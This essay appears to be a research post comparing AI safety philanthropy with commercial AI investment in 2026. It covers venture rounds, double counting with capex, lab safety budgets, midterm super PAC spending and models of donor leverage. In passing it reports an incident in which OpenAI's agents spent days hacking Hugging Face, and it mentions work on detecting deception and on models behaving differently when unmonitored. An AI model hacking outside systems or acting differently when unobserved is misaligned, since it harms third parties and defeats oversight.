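According to CB Insights, OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion in the nine months. Together they received almost a third of all venture investment and 46% of venture investment in AI. If Anthropic counts as a mission-driven company, nearly a fifth of AI venture investment went to a mission-driven company.

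The table starts with CB Insights' AI total and subtracts the amounts raised by the largest fundraisers. AltAssets' *AI megadeals helped global VC investment surge to record $330.9bn in Q1* (2026) gives $20 billion for xAI and $16 billion for the self-driving car company Waymo. KPMG gives $12 billion for Prometheus, an American AI start-up, and $7.4 billion for DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) puts the first quarter's five largest US deals at $195.6 billion, which leaves about $7 billion for Databricks after subtracting the other four. Databricks also raised $5 billion in the third quarter.

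| Companies removed | Money they raised ($ billion) | AI investment left ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 495.5 |
| OpenAI | 132.0 | 363.5 |
| Anthropic | 95.0 | 268.5 |
| xAI and Waymo | 36.0 | 232.5 |
| Prometheus, Databricks, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence | 36.4 | 196.1 |

Eight companies raised about 60% of the money. Thousands of others raised the remaining $196 billion, which is still about a hundred times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in all of 2026.

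Investment outside the two labs was highest in the third quarter, even though Crunchbase's totals fell from $305 billion in the first quarter to $205 billion in the second and $159 billion in the third. OpenAI and Anthropic raised about $153 billion of the first quarter's total and $65 billion of the second's. Other companies raised about $152 billion in the first quarter, $140 billion in the second and $159 billion in the third, when a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each.

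The dollar value of smaller deals hasn't shrunk much either. In the US, rounds below $100 million fell from 43.8% of venture investment in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026, according to Stanford and colleagues. Their share fell because the largest rounds grew so much. The smaller rounds were worth about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, they will total about $103 billion in 2026.

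Many small start-ups still have to share that money. The average deal CB Insights recorded in 2026 was $49.8 million, but the median was $3.4 million, roughly the most that Halcyon Futures offers a new nonprofit. A typical venture round is therefore not much larger than a large philanthropic grant. The very large rounds are a different kind of financing, and some are closer to funding for infrastructure such as a power station.

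### How much goes to agents

Estimates of investment in agents vary much more than estimates of total AI investment. *Agentic AI Funding Hits $2.51B Year-to-Date* (Ellison, 2026) gives $2.51 billion from 65 deals in the first half of 2026. The article is weak evidence because it names no source for the total and seems to be machine-written, since the byline describes Ellison as a "Forkast mind". An estimate of $12 billion for a single quarter also circulates, without a clear source or definition.

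New Market Pitch's *Agentic AI Startup Funding 2025-2026* is more useful because it lists every deal it counts. It includes only companies that devote more than 80% of their activity to agents and excludes copilots, which are AI assistants built into other software. Its 31 deals from January to June 2026 total $3.25 billion, which is more than Ellison's total even though it counts fewer than half as many deals.

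Two companies account for 60% of the $3.25 billion. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, raised $1 billion, and Sierra, which makes customer service agents, raised $950 million. If New Market Pitch had classed Cognition as a coding company instead, the total would fall to $2.25 billion, lower than Ellison's.

New Market Pitch's list is surely incomplete. It leaves out rounds that companies didn't announce or give an amount for, and it has no deals from Asia-Pacific or Latin America, which New Market Pitch suggests may partly reflect a bias towards English-language announcements. But Stanford and colleagues also list Cognition among the second quarter's rounds of $1 billion or more, which independently supports the list's largest deal.

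The table uses this list for the first half and adds rounds from the third quarter. Huxiu reports that Cognition raised at least another $2 billion that quarter, and that Cognition, Harvey and Lovable raised $2.95 billion between them. Harvey makes AI software for lawyers, and Lovable builds apps from written descriptions.

| Definition | What it adds | Added ($ billion) | Total, January–September 2026 ($ billion) |
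|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Start-ups that mainly make agents | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Middle | Harvey and Lovable | 0.95 | 6.2 |
| Wide | OpenAI and Anthropic | 227 | 233 |

The narrow total is a minimum because it includes only one third-quarter round, Cognition's. The middle total is even less complete because it should cover every coding assistant and similar application but includes only two. The investment firm Jinqiu tracked 25 venture firms in the third quarter and found that the business AI applications they backed raised $5.18 billion, including the $2.95 billion above. Counting the full $5.18 billion gives a rough upper figure of about $8.4 billion for the middle total, though some of those applications have little to do with agents.

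The wide definition, which counts everything the frontier labs raise as agent investment, overstates the total because the same money pays for chatbots and for research with many uses. But agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are now central to what the labs sell, and if only a tenth of the money went to agents, that would be about $23 billion, nearly four times the middle total. Most investment in agents is therefore probably inside the frontier labs, where no tracker can measure it.

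The $12 billion estimate probably also includes some companies that do much more than make agents. In the third quarter, for instance, adding the Databricks and Safe Superintelligence rounds to the $2.95 billion would give almost $13 billion.

Acquisitions can distort these totals even more. SpaceX has announced that it will buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion. That price is nearly ten times the middle total, but it isn't venture investment, because the buyer pays shareholders for shares they already own and the company doesn't necessarily get any money to spend.

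None of these totals shows how much investors put into augmentation tools. New Market Pitch deliberately excludes most of them. Its category for agents that need human approval contains one deal, worth $40 million, or less than 1% of the $4.74 billion it counted over twelve months. The middle total includes Harvey, although a lawyer who uses it to draft a contract and then checks every clause is using it as an augmentation tool.

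### When investors are also suppliers

Some of the labs' largest investors also sell them computing power. Dun's digest of start-up news, *Sub-$10M Seeds Fueling Agentic AI Infra for Enterprise Security, Compliance, Search*, links Amazon's investment of up to $25 billion in Anthropic to a cloud contract worth more than $100 billion over ten years. If Anthropic spread its spending evenly, at about $10 billion a year, Amazon's full investment could cover the first two and a half years of the contract.

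According to Huxiu, Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion in Anthropic and $2 billion in xAI. That money can return to Nvidia indirectly when a lab uses it to rent computing from a cloud company, which then buys more chips from Nvidia.

KPMG reports that corporate investors took part in rounds worth $149.1 billion in the second quarter, about two-thirds of all venture investment. Huxiu cites a PitchBook estimate of 87.9% for AI investment in the US. KPMG's figure counts the whole of any round that a corporation joined, and PitchBook's probably does too, so corporations may not have supplied most of the money. For example, all $65 billion of Anthropic's May round would count, though the parts led by Google and Amazon came to only $15 billion.

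Circular deals can make sense for both sides. A lab with a good product and little cash can pay for computing with shares, and its supplier gets a large customer. But the deals are risky for the supplier because its sales depend on its own investments. If the lab fails, the supplier loses both a customer and the value of its shares in the lab.

The main question is whether customers outside the circle will eventually pay for the computing, and there is some good evidence that they will. Dominguez cites an index from the payments company Ramp in which 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in September and 40.6% paid OpenAI. But the same index shows spending per company levelling off, and the labs signed their computing contracts expecting a lot of growth.

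### Counting the same dollar in capex

Adding venture investment to the largest cloud companies' capital spending counts some money twice. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends $2 billion on staff and pays the cloud company the other $8 billion for computing. The cloud company then spends that $8 billion on servers, so the same money is counted as both venture investment and capital spending.

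| Step | Venture total ($ billion) | Capex total ($ billion) | Spent on staff or servers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company invests in the lab | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab pays its staff | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lab pays the cloud company for computing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company buys servers | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **10** |

Adding the first two totals gives $18 billion, but that counts $8 billion twice because it changed hands twice. The two companies spent only $10 billion on staff and servers.

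The double counting would occur even if the investment weren't circular. If a pension fund had invested the $10 billion, the venture total would still be $10 billion and the capex total $8 billion, with the same $8 billion counted in both. Circular investment has the additional problem that the cloud company is paying for its own sales.

In practice the sums don't match so neatly within a year, because a cloud company usually buys servers first and recovers the cost from several years of rent, and a lab may take years to spend what it raises.

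The labs' computing bills still give a rough limit on the overlap. OpenAI and Anthropic will spend about $78 billion on computing in 2026 if OpenAI keeps to its $50 billion commitment and Anthropic's spending stays at its third-quarter level. At most, all of that could also be counted in the hyperscalers' capex. The true overlap is smaller, because customers' payments cover part of the bills and some of the money goes to other suppliers, such as SpaceX. But the two labs raised $227 billion in nine months, so a large part of the overlap may come in later years.

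Start-ups that build data centres create a similar problem. Crusoe, for example, raised $3.9 billion in the third quarter. If it spends that money on buildings and equipment, the spending will be included in a survey of all data centre construction, but not in the four hyperscalers' capex. Adding the survey's total to a venture total would then count the $3.9 billion twice.

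## Which kinds of spending can be compared

Counting the same dollar twice is only one of the ways a comparison of AI spending can go wrong. A comparable pair is two spending figures that buy the same kind of thing over the same period. Four tests help to find one:

- Both sums pay for the same function, such as research or election advertising.
- Both cover the same period on the same accounting basis. A year's payments shouldn't go next to a five-year pledge.
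- Both buy the same kind of input. Researchers' pay and servers are different inputs, even when both go into research.
- No dollar is on both sides.

Almost no pair of spending figures passes all four tests cleanly. A failure matters less if the rough size and direction of the resulting error are known.

### What is wrong with 1 to 400

The headline ratio compares the $1.85 billion that the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026 with the four hyperscalers' $730 billion of planned capital spending. These sums are not comparable in purpose, because most of the capital spending has little to do with developing frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, including both its research and its services to customers.

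The accounting also differs, since the giving is mostly promises and the capex is mostly cash. Spreading Coefficient Giving's commitments over two years cuts the giving to about $1.53 billion. Capex can also be spread over time. If a year's purchases cost about an eighth of their price in each year of use, as in the Alphabet example, then the $1.39 trillion that the four companies will have spent from 2024 to 2026 costs about $174 billion this year. The ratio is then about 1 to 110. This leaves out anything bought before 2024, but it shows that accounting alone can shrink the ratio almost fourfold.

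The ratio also fails on input, and no accounting adjustment can fix the difference between people's pay and machines.

Some dollars are counted on both sides of the headline ratio, but they make little difference. If safety groups spent a fifth of their grants on rented computing, that would be $370 million, or 0.05% of the capex.

The ratio of 1 to 400 is adequate as a rough comparison of two flows of money, but it is a poor guide to how much work goes into safety. Estimating that requires comparing narrower categories of spending.

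### Safety research inside and outside the labs

Much AI safety funding pays for policy work, training and new organisations, so the first step is to separate out technical research. Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave $157 million in 2025, 45% of the $351 million that Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. If the same share of the $1.53 billion from all funders for 2026 goes to technical research, that is about $680 million. Public programmes add about $134 million, bringing the total to roughly $0.8 billion. The total would be $0.6 billion if the share were 30%, and just over $1 billion if it were 60%.

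No frontier lab publishes its safety budget. The best clue comes from Anthropic, where safety work used about 6% of research computing in one week of July. Anthropic's research computing will probably cost about $17 billion this year, and 6% of that is about $1 billion.

The table also includes the cost of safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds about 300 people, so the low case assumes 300 safety staff at $1 million each. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the assumptions about the other four labs are guesses.

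| Labs' safety spending, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing (6% of $17 billion) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Other labs' computing (0%, 2% or 6% of $83 billion) | 0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Staff (300 or 600 at $1 million, or 1,000 at $2 million) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **1.3** | **3.3** | **8.0** |

The high case assumes that every lab gives safety the same share of its computing as Anthropic, which talks about safety more than most of its rivals. The true figure could fall outside this range. If the week in July was unusual and Anthropic's normal share is 3%, the low case drops to $0.8 billion, the same as the total spent outside the labs. The labs probably spend more on safety research than everyone else, perhaps four times as much.

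Both sums look small next to the labs' total research spending. Their research computing costs roughly $100 billion a year, and Anthropic's accounts offer a rough guide to how much staff would add. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Taken at face value, those figures imply costs of $97 billion in six months.

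Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that most of that loss was a non-cash charge from revaluing notes as Anthropic's share price rose, and that cash flow was positive, at $3.9 billion. If customers paid about as fast as Anthropic recorded revenue, the company spent around $12.4 billion in cash. Computing took $8.9 billion of that, leaving $3.5 billion for everything else. If a third of the remainder went to research staff, their pay added about a fifth to the cost of research computing.

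Adding 20% for all five labs brings their research spending to about $120 billion. Spending on safety research outside the labs is then about $1 for every $150 the labs spend on all research. Safety research inside the labs accounts for somewhere between $1 in every $90 and $1 in every $15 of their research spending.

The two sides of this pair are comparable in period and input, since both buy salaries and computing in 2026. Double counting is a slightly bigger problem, because some money could belong to either side. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, for instance, is a lab's money paying for outside research. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting safety inspections between frontier labs. If a lab's own staff did the inspecting, donor money would pay for work inside a lab. But these sums are too small to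 change the ratio much.

Spending is a bit harder to compare by function, because outside researchers and a lab's own safety staff have different advantages. Coefficient Giving mentions that Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. An OpenAI employee might have reached the same conclusions, but people outside the company would have had less reason to believe them. But a lab's own safety staff can get a model changed before its release, which outside researchers usually can't.

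### Researchers and their computers

Headcounts avoid the problem of comparing spending on salaries with spending on servers. By a rough count, 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers rose from 300 to 600 over the same period. If it has kept increasing at that rate, there are about 750 now.

The labs don't publish how many people work on capabilities, so the number has to be estimated from spending. If the five labs spend $20 billion a year on research staff, at $1–2 million per person, they employ 10,000 to 20,000 researchers. That gives 13 to 27 people working on capabilities for every technical safety researcher. Because this estimate rests on a chain of assumptions, it's safest to conclude only that the ratio is in the tens rather than the hundreds.

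Counting a lab's published papers would overstate the share of its researchers' time spent on safety, because the lab has good commercial reasons to publish its safety research and to keep its best capabilities research secret.

The gap in computing is much wider. Nvidia's $250 million pledge to British researchers comes to $50 million a year for academic labs working on agent safety, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the researchers will receive computing capacity from British cloud companies rather than cash.

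The $250 million covers more than one year, so only $50 million of it should be compared with a year of the labs' spending. That is about one two-thousandth of what the five labs spend on research computing, and about a twentieth of what Anthropic seems to spend on computing for safety alone. The comparison with Anthropic's safety spending is better because both sums serve the same purpose.

Counting chips gives a similar answer. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $50 million rents about 2,850 H100s for a year. At the end of 2025, the five labs' research used the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s, or 1,200 times as many. The labs have added a lot of computing since.

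Independent researchers also buy computing with their grants. If they spend a fifth of their $0.8 billion on it, which is another guess, they have about $210 million worth of computing a year, including Nvidia's gift. The labs have nearly 500 times as much. Academics can also use public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI, but those machines serve many other sciences as well.

These estimates help explain why the money ratios are so lopsided. The labs have many more people, and they also give each person much more to work with. A researcher at a frontier lab has, on average, about $7 million of computing to use each year. If about 450 of the 750 technical safety researchers work outside the labs, each of those 450 has less than $500,000.

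### Election spending in 2026

Spending on the US midterm elections in November is the easiest to compare. Both sides paid for campaigning in the same election cycle, and much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, so outsiders can add it up.

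Leading the Future, the main industry-backed network, wanted lighter regulation. It had more than $100 million in backing from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. Its nonprofit arm received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

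The safety side overtook the industry side in about two months. By April the industry side's "pro-innovation" groups had spent $8.15 million and the "pro-safety" groups $3.56 million, according to a spending tracker run by the newsletter Transformer (2026). In late June Fortune (2026) cited figures from the same tracker of $22 million for the industry side and nearly $28 million for the safety side.

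Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) puts Leading the Future's general election spending up to October 26 at $7.4 million. Adding that to June's $22 million gives just over $29 million, so about $30 million is a fair estimate for the industry side.

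On the safety side, Hashim and Irwin mention $1.2 million from Guardrails Alliance, $4 million from Tomorrow Together, and $3 million that Public First gave to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a candidate in San Francisco. If none of this was in June's count, adding it brings the safety side's total to about $36 million, or $1.20 for each dollar from industry. The true figure may be higher, since this leaves out Public First's other spending after June. It also leaves out the last days of the campaign.

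One primary accounts for most of the difference between the two networks' spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that against Bores, so the other network spent about $13 million supporting him. Bores lost. Excluding this race, the two networks spent almost the same amount.

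Using money raised instead of money spent would change the comparison considerably. In April, Leading the Future's network said it had raised more than $140 million, nearly four times what the safety side spent, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But in June, WYSU (2026), a public radio station, put the amount raised at just over $75 million, of which Leading the Future had spent less than a third. Some promised money never arrived because Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected.

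Transfers between affiliated groups can also lead to double counting. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission. Adding those payments to the affiliates' spending on candidates would overstate the network's spending by up to $20 million.

Anthropic is the hardest funder to classify. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups, and it counts Anthropic among them. Anthropic is part of the industry, but if its political money counts as industry money, most of Public First's probably does too, which leaves little safety-side money to compare. For this comparison, it makes more sense to sort groups by the policy they support than by who funds them. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred its gifts to Public First's nonprofit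 from being used on elections, so those gifts don't belong in the election totals under either method.

A category can also be too broad to be useful. White's *Election results* tracks AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together. By election night, they had spent $112 million on the general election, about 15 times what Leading the Future had spent on it a week earlier.

Even this pair doesn't serve exactly the same function. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. Money may decide who wins a close race, but it mostly buys goodwill when the candidate is sure to win. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

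### Companies that make tools and companies that make agents

Companies that make augmentation or reasoning tools and companies that make agents both raise venture money, so the two groups' inputs are easy to compare. But it is hard to decide which group a company belongs to.

Humans&, which wants AI to help people work together, raised $480 million in January 2026. Start-ups that mainly make agents raised at least $5.25 billion from January to September. The ratio of funding for tools to funding for agents is therefore 1 to 11, but almost all the tools funding went to Humans&, which has promised to help people rather than replace them. If it ends up selling agents, almost no tools funding would be left.

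Other choices give almost any answer:

- Elicit, the clearest case of a reasoning tool, raised $22 million. Using it alone gives about 1 to 240, and fails the test of period because the round was in February 2025.
- Comparing the one deal for agents that need human approval with the rest of New Market Pitch's list gives about 1 to 120.
- Harvey and Lovable raised about $0.95 billion between them. Adding both to the tools side, with Humans&, gives about 1 to 4.
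- Adding OpenAI and Anthropic to the agent side gives about 1 to 490. But a student who asks ChatGPT to find the holes in an essay is using it as an augmentation tool, so some of that money belongs on the other side.

Agent companies almost certainly raise more. How much more depends so heavily on a few labels that no single ratio deserves much trust.

### The results together

| Pair, 2026 | Amounts | Ratio | Confidence |
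|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research outside labs to safety research inside | $0.8 billion to $1.3–8 billion | 1 to 1.6–10 | Low |
| Safety research outside labs to labs' total research | $0.8 billion to $120 billion | About 1 to 150 | Medium for the order of magnitude |
| Safety research inside labs to labs' total research | $1.3–8 billion to $120 billion | 1 to 15–90 | Low |
| Technical safety researchers to people building capabilities | 750 to 10,000–20,000 | 1 to 13–27 | Low |
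| Independent researchers' computing to labs' research computing | $0.21 billion to $100 billion | About 1 to 500 | Low |
| Nvidia's pledge to labs' research computing | $50 million to $100 billion | About 1 to 2,000 | Medium |
| Industry-backed to safety-minded midterm spending | $30 million to $36 million | 1 to 1.2 | Fairly high |
| Tool companies to agent companies, January–September | $0.48 billion to $5.25 billion | 1 to 11 | Very low |

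The gap between philanthropic and commercial spending is widest in computing and much narrower in staffing. In the midterms, the safety side spent more than its opponents, but the two sides' combined spending equals only about 50 minutes of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

### When safety research makes models better

Every row about research is open to the objection that safety and capabilities work overlap, so perhaps no one can say how much money goes to each. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also makes it a much better product. Tools for finding out why a model produces deceptive answers can also help engineers fix ordinary mistakes.

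Work that makes a model more capable can also make it safer, because the model may understand its instructions better and cause fewer accidents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and a generous reader could count everything the company does under that heading. But Mowshowitz interprets the same filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself. A label broad enough to cover both safety research and self-improving AI can't be used to compare spending on the two.

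The best way to separate a lab's mission-driven spending from its commercial spending is to ask what it would still pay for if it had no customers. Teaching a model to follow complicated instructions would fail this test, since customers want that. Checking whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest it is not being monitored would mostly pass. The test is imperfect because a company that cared only about profit would also pay for some safety work to avoid scandals. Applying it also requires inside knowledge that outsiders rarely have.

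Another reply is to estimate how much the overlap could change the comparison. If half of the labs' safety spending in the middle case is really product work, the safety figure falls from $3.3 billion to about $1.6 billion, which is twice the outside total instead of four times. If instead a tenth of the labs' other research counts as safety, the figure rises to about $15 billion, or an eighth of all their research spending. The second change is far larger because the labs spend so much more on capabilities research than on safety. Someone who thinks ordinary capabilities work does a lot for safety should therefore give these ratios very little weight.

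The objection also applies to outside research, since labs can use published papers in their products. Funders have mixed aims as well. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences' wider AI programme is more about beneficial uses and faster progress in AI than about safety, and Manifund counts only its safety grants. But the objection barely affects the computing gap, because a university group with a few hundred chips has the same computing power however its research is classified.

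### A better ratio and a bigger gap

The headline ratio is more useful for tracking a trend than for comparing spending on safety with spending on capabilities, as long as its flaws stay about the same from year to year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI safety funders ($ billion) | 0.57 | 1.85 | +1.3 |
| Four hyperscalers' capex ($ billion) | 410 | 730 | +320 |
| Ratio | 1 to 720 | 1 to 400 | Nearly halved |
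| Gap ($ billion) | 409 | 728 | +319 |

The ratio improved because giving grew 3.3-fold while capex grew 1.8-fold. The gap in dollars still widened because capex started from a much larger base. To keep the gap the same, funders would have had to give an extra $320 billion in 2026, more than 560 times everything they gave in 2025.

The ratio still improves when Coefficient's commitments are spread over two years, from about 1:980 in 2025 to 1:480 in 2026, so the way funders record multi-year grants doesn't explain the improvement. Missing data for 2025 exaggerates the change a little, but complete data would still show an improvement.

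The ratio is the better measure of whether donors' interest in safety is growing faster than companies' building programmes, and in 2026 donors' interest is clearly growing faster. But it would be unrealistic to extend the trend very far. If both sides kept growing at this year's rates, donors would catch up in about ten years, when they would be giving more than $200 trillion a year, which exceeds the world's current annual output.

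The dollar gap is the better measure for donors who want to buy what the companies buy. Building a safety-focused rival to Amazon's data centres would take billions of dollars, and a donor is further from having that much than a year ago. The gap mostly doesn't matter to a donor who wants to fund 20 more researchers, except where it has pushed up researchers' salaries.

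## What the ratios say about leverage

Leverage is the change that each dollar given causes, either in outcomes or in how other people spend their money. A donor who pays for 20 more researchers usually hopes to get more than the papers those researchers write. Other donors may fund the same group later, or an AI company may start using its methods. The hyperscalers spend about $400 for every dollar of AI safety giving. This ratio shows how much money grants might influence, but not how easily they can influence it.

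### Three meanings of one word

Funders use "leverage" to mean three things. Often they mean follow-on money, which other donors and investors put into a project after an early grant. They may also mean a change in how companies spend their own money, as when a lab shifts computing power from building products to testing them. Or they may mean marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, whether or not it affects anyone else's spending.

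A grant can have high leverage in one sense and low leverage in another. If a donor pays a mathematician to prove a theorem that nobody else would have funded, and the theorem turns out to matter, the grant has high marginal value even though it attracted no other money. A start-up that raises $50 million after a $100,000 grant has attracted a lot of follow-on money, but the grant has no marginal value if the product is useless.

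For follow-on money and redirected company money, the same formula works:

leverage = (probability with the grant − probability without it) × money moved ÷ grant

Suppose a $2 million research project raises the chance that a frontier lab will move $200 million of computing to safety work from 10% to 15%. The leverage is 0.05 × 200 ÷ 2, or $5 for each dollar given. If the lab was certain to move the money anyway, the leverage is zero.

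Estimating the good done by moving money requires subtracting the good that money would have done otherwise. The charity evaluator GiveWell has studied this problem, mostly in global health. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes a hypothetical charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250. The charity's $5,000 therefore saved 750 extra lives, at $6.67 each. Ignoring the 250 gives $5 a life and makes the charity look a third more cost-effective than it is.

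### Why follow-on funding flatters the first funder

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives an extreme example of follow-on money. In August 2023, four people gave $143,000 through Manifund to start a research group called Timaeus. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That is more than $1,100 for each dollar of the seed grant.

The leverage was surely much lower. Suppose that in 2023 a well-informed observer would have put the chance of such a large grant at 5% with the seed money and 4% without it. The formula gives 0.01 × 160 ÷ 0.143, or about $11 per dollar of seed money. Coefficient would presumably have spent the $160 million on other AI safety work. If that work would have been 90% as good, the improvement is worth about $1.10 per dollar, plus whatever Timaeus achieved with the seed money. These probabilities are invented, but any realistic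 ones would give a figure far below 1,100.

Counting only successes also inflates the ratio. Manifund defends focusing on a few successes because giving is "hits-based", meaning that a handful of great grants can make up for many failures. That's reasonable, but the failures still cost money. If the Timaeus grant was one of 50 similar grants, the whole group cost about $7 million, and the ratio falls to 22 to 1, even before accounting for what would have happened without the grants.

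Several funders can also claim credit for the same follow-on money. If each of the four people behind the seed grant claimed all of Resolution's funding, their claims would total $640 million. GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* (2011) describes an extreme case in which 50 million donors each give $1 on condition that all the others do, and each claims leverage of 50 million to one.

GiveWell also suspects that very high claimed leverage is a bad sign. A funder that has paid 90% of a project's costs would probably have found the other 10% if it had to. A donor who supplies the last 10% can claim that each dollar brought in $9 more, but may only have covered a cost the bigger funder would otherwise have paid.

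GiveWell carefully estimated these effects for nine charities and found them modest. Compared with simply counting everybody's costs, the adjustments made charities look anywhere from 20% worse to twice as good. AI grants could have more leverage than bed nets and deworming pills, since a new research field has fewer established funders. Still, nothing in GiveWell's table is close to a ratio of 1,100, and Halcyon's $500 million of follow-on funding needs the same corrections before it can count as leverage.

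How much good a grant does depends heavily on the chance that someone else would have paid. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) puts the chance that another large funder would step in to pay for a malaria programme at 20% in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65% in Togo. It also estimates that money from one such funder, the Global Fund, would otherwise do about 14% as much good. If that 14% applies in both places, a grant keeps about 83% of its apparent value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. In reply to a reader who asked about the source of the 20% and 65% probabilities, GiveWell called them "necessarily subjective guesses".

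### An extra $100 million in four models

The size of commercial spending can make a donor's money more valuable, less valuable or neither, depending on how spending turns into results. The table shows the effect of adding $100 million to AI safety giving under four simple models, where s is the $1.85 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026 and c is the hyperscalers' $730 billion of capex. In the last column, c is the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects for 2027.

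| Model | What value depends on | Effect of an extra $100 million | Change in that effect if c is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest for share | s/(s+c) | Share rises by 0.014 percentage points | Falls by 27% |
| Logarithmic returns | ln(s) | Value rises by 0.053 units | None |
| Method that labs adopt | Chance of adoption × c | $73 million of improvement, in the example below | Rises by 37% |
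| Threshold | Whether s passes a fixed level | Nothing, until s crosses it | None, if the level stays put |

In the contest model, only each side's share of the total matters. Donors have about 0.253% now and would have 0.266% with the extra money. They would need to give $7.4 billion a year to reach 1%. People seem to have this model in mind when they look at the 1-to-400 ratio and despair.

Comparing shares of spending is a good guide to leverage only if both sides are competing for the same thing, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Most capex isn't like that, since Amazon's server purchases don't undo safety research. Elections fit much better, but the opposing money there is about $30 million, not $730 billion. The safety side's $36 million was 55% of the two sides' midterm spending, and another $10 million would have raised that to 61%. The same $10 million moves the share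 more than 4,000 times as far in the election as it does against capex. However, a share of spending isn't a share of the vote, and Alex Bores lost his primary even though more AI money supported him than opposed him.

With logarithmic returns, c drops out, and the extra $100 million adds ln(1.95/1.85), or about 0.053 units of benefit. The units have no meaning by themselves, but doubling s always adds 0.69 of them, so the extra money provides about 8% of the benefit of a doubling. On a stricter count, the forum post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* puts 2026 giving at about $1.6 billion, which would raise the gain only slightly, to 0.061 units. Growth in giving affects the gain more. In 2025, when the main funders gave $566 million, another $100 million would have added 0.163 units, three times as much as now.

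In *Areas of endeavour*, Owen Cotton-Barratt explains where the logarithm comes from. His example is a field of equally valuable problems, of which ten cost $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. Researchers who start with the easy problems solve the first ten for $10 million, the next ten for $100 million and the last ten for $1 billion. Each batch does as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much, so the total good done grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

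Real researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, but this may not matter much. Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns are logarithmic, an extra unit of money does a fifth as much good after 1,000 units of spending as after 200. When the researchers in the model worked on every problem at once, without knowing which were easy, the extra unit did about a quarter as much. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds support for the logarithmic pattern in data on drug approvals, the history of research and other evidence.

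The model fits if AI safety consists of many separate problems of very different difficulty. Much technical work plausibly fits that description, since detecting deception, securing a model against theft and testing whether it helps people make weapons are fairly separate problems. Cotton-Barratt warns that the pattern can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and he assumes that no single discovery matters far more than the rest. If making advanced AI safe depends on one hard breakthrough, spending could achieve very little for years until that breakthrough produced almost all of the benefit.

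The third model is the optimistic one. Researchers invent a method, labs adopt it, and it improves money that donors never had to raise. The value is:

value = added chance of adoption × share of spending affected × improvement per dollar × c

Suppose the extra $100 million makes adoption 10 percentage points more likely, and the method would make a tenth of capex 1% more effective. The expected value is $73 million, which is less than the grant. If capex grows to $1 trillion, the grant breaks even with no change in the research. If the method affects a tenth of the five frontier labs' $120 billion in research spending, rather than a tenth of capex, the expected value is only $12 million.

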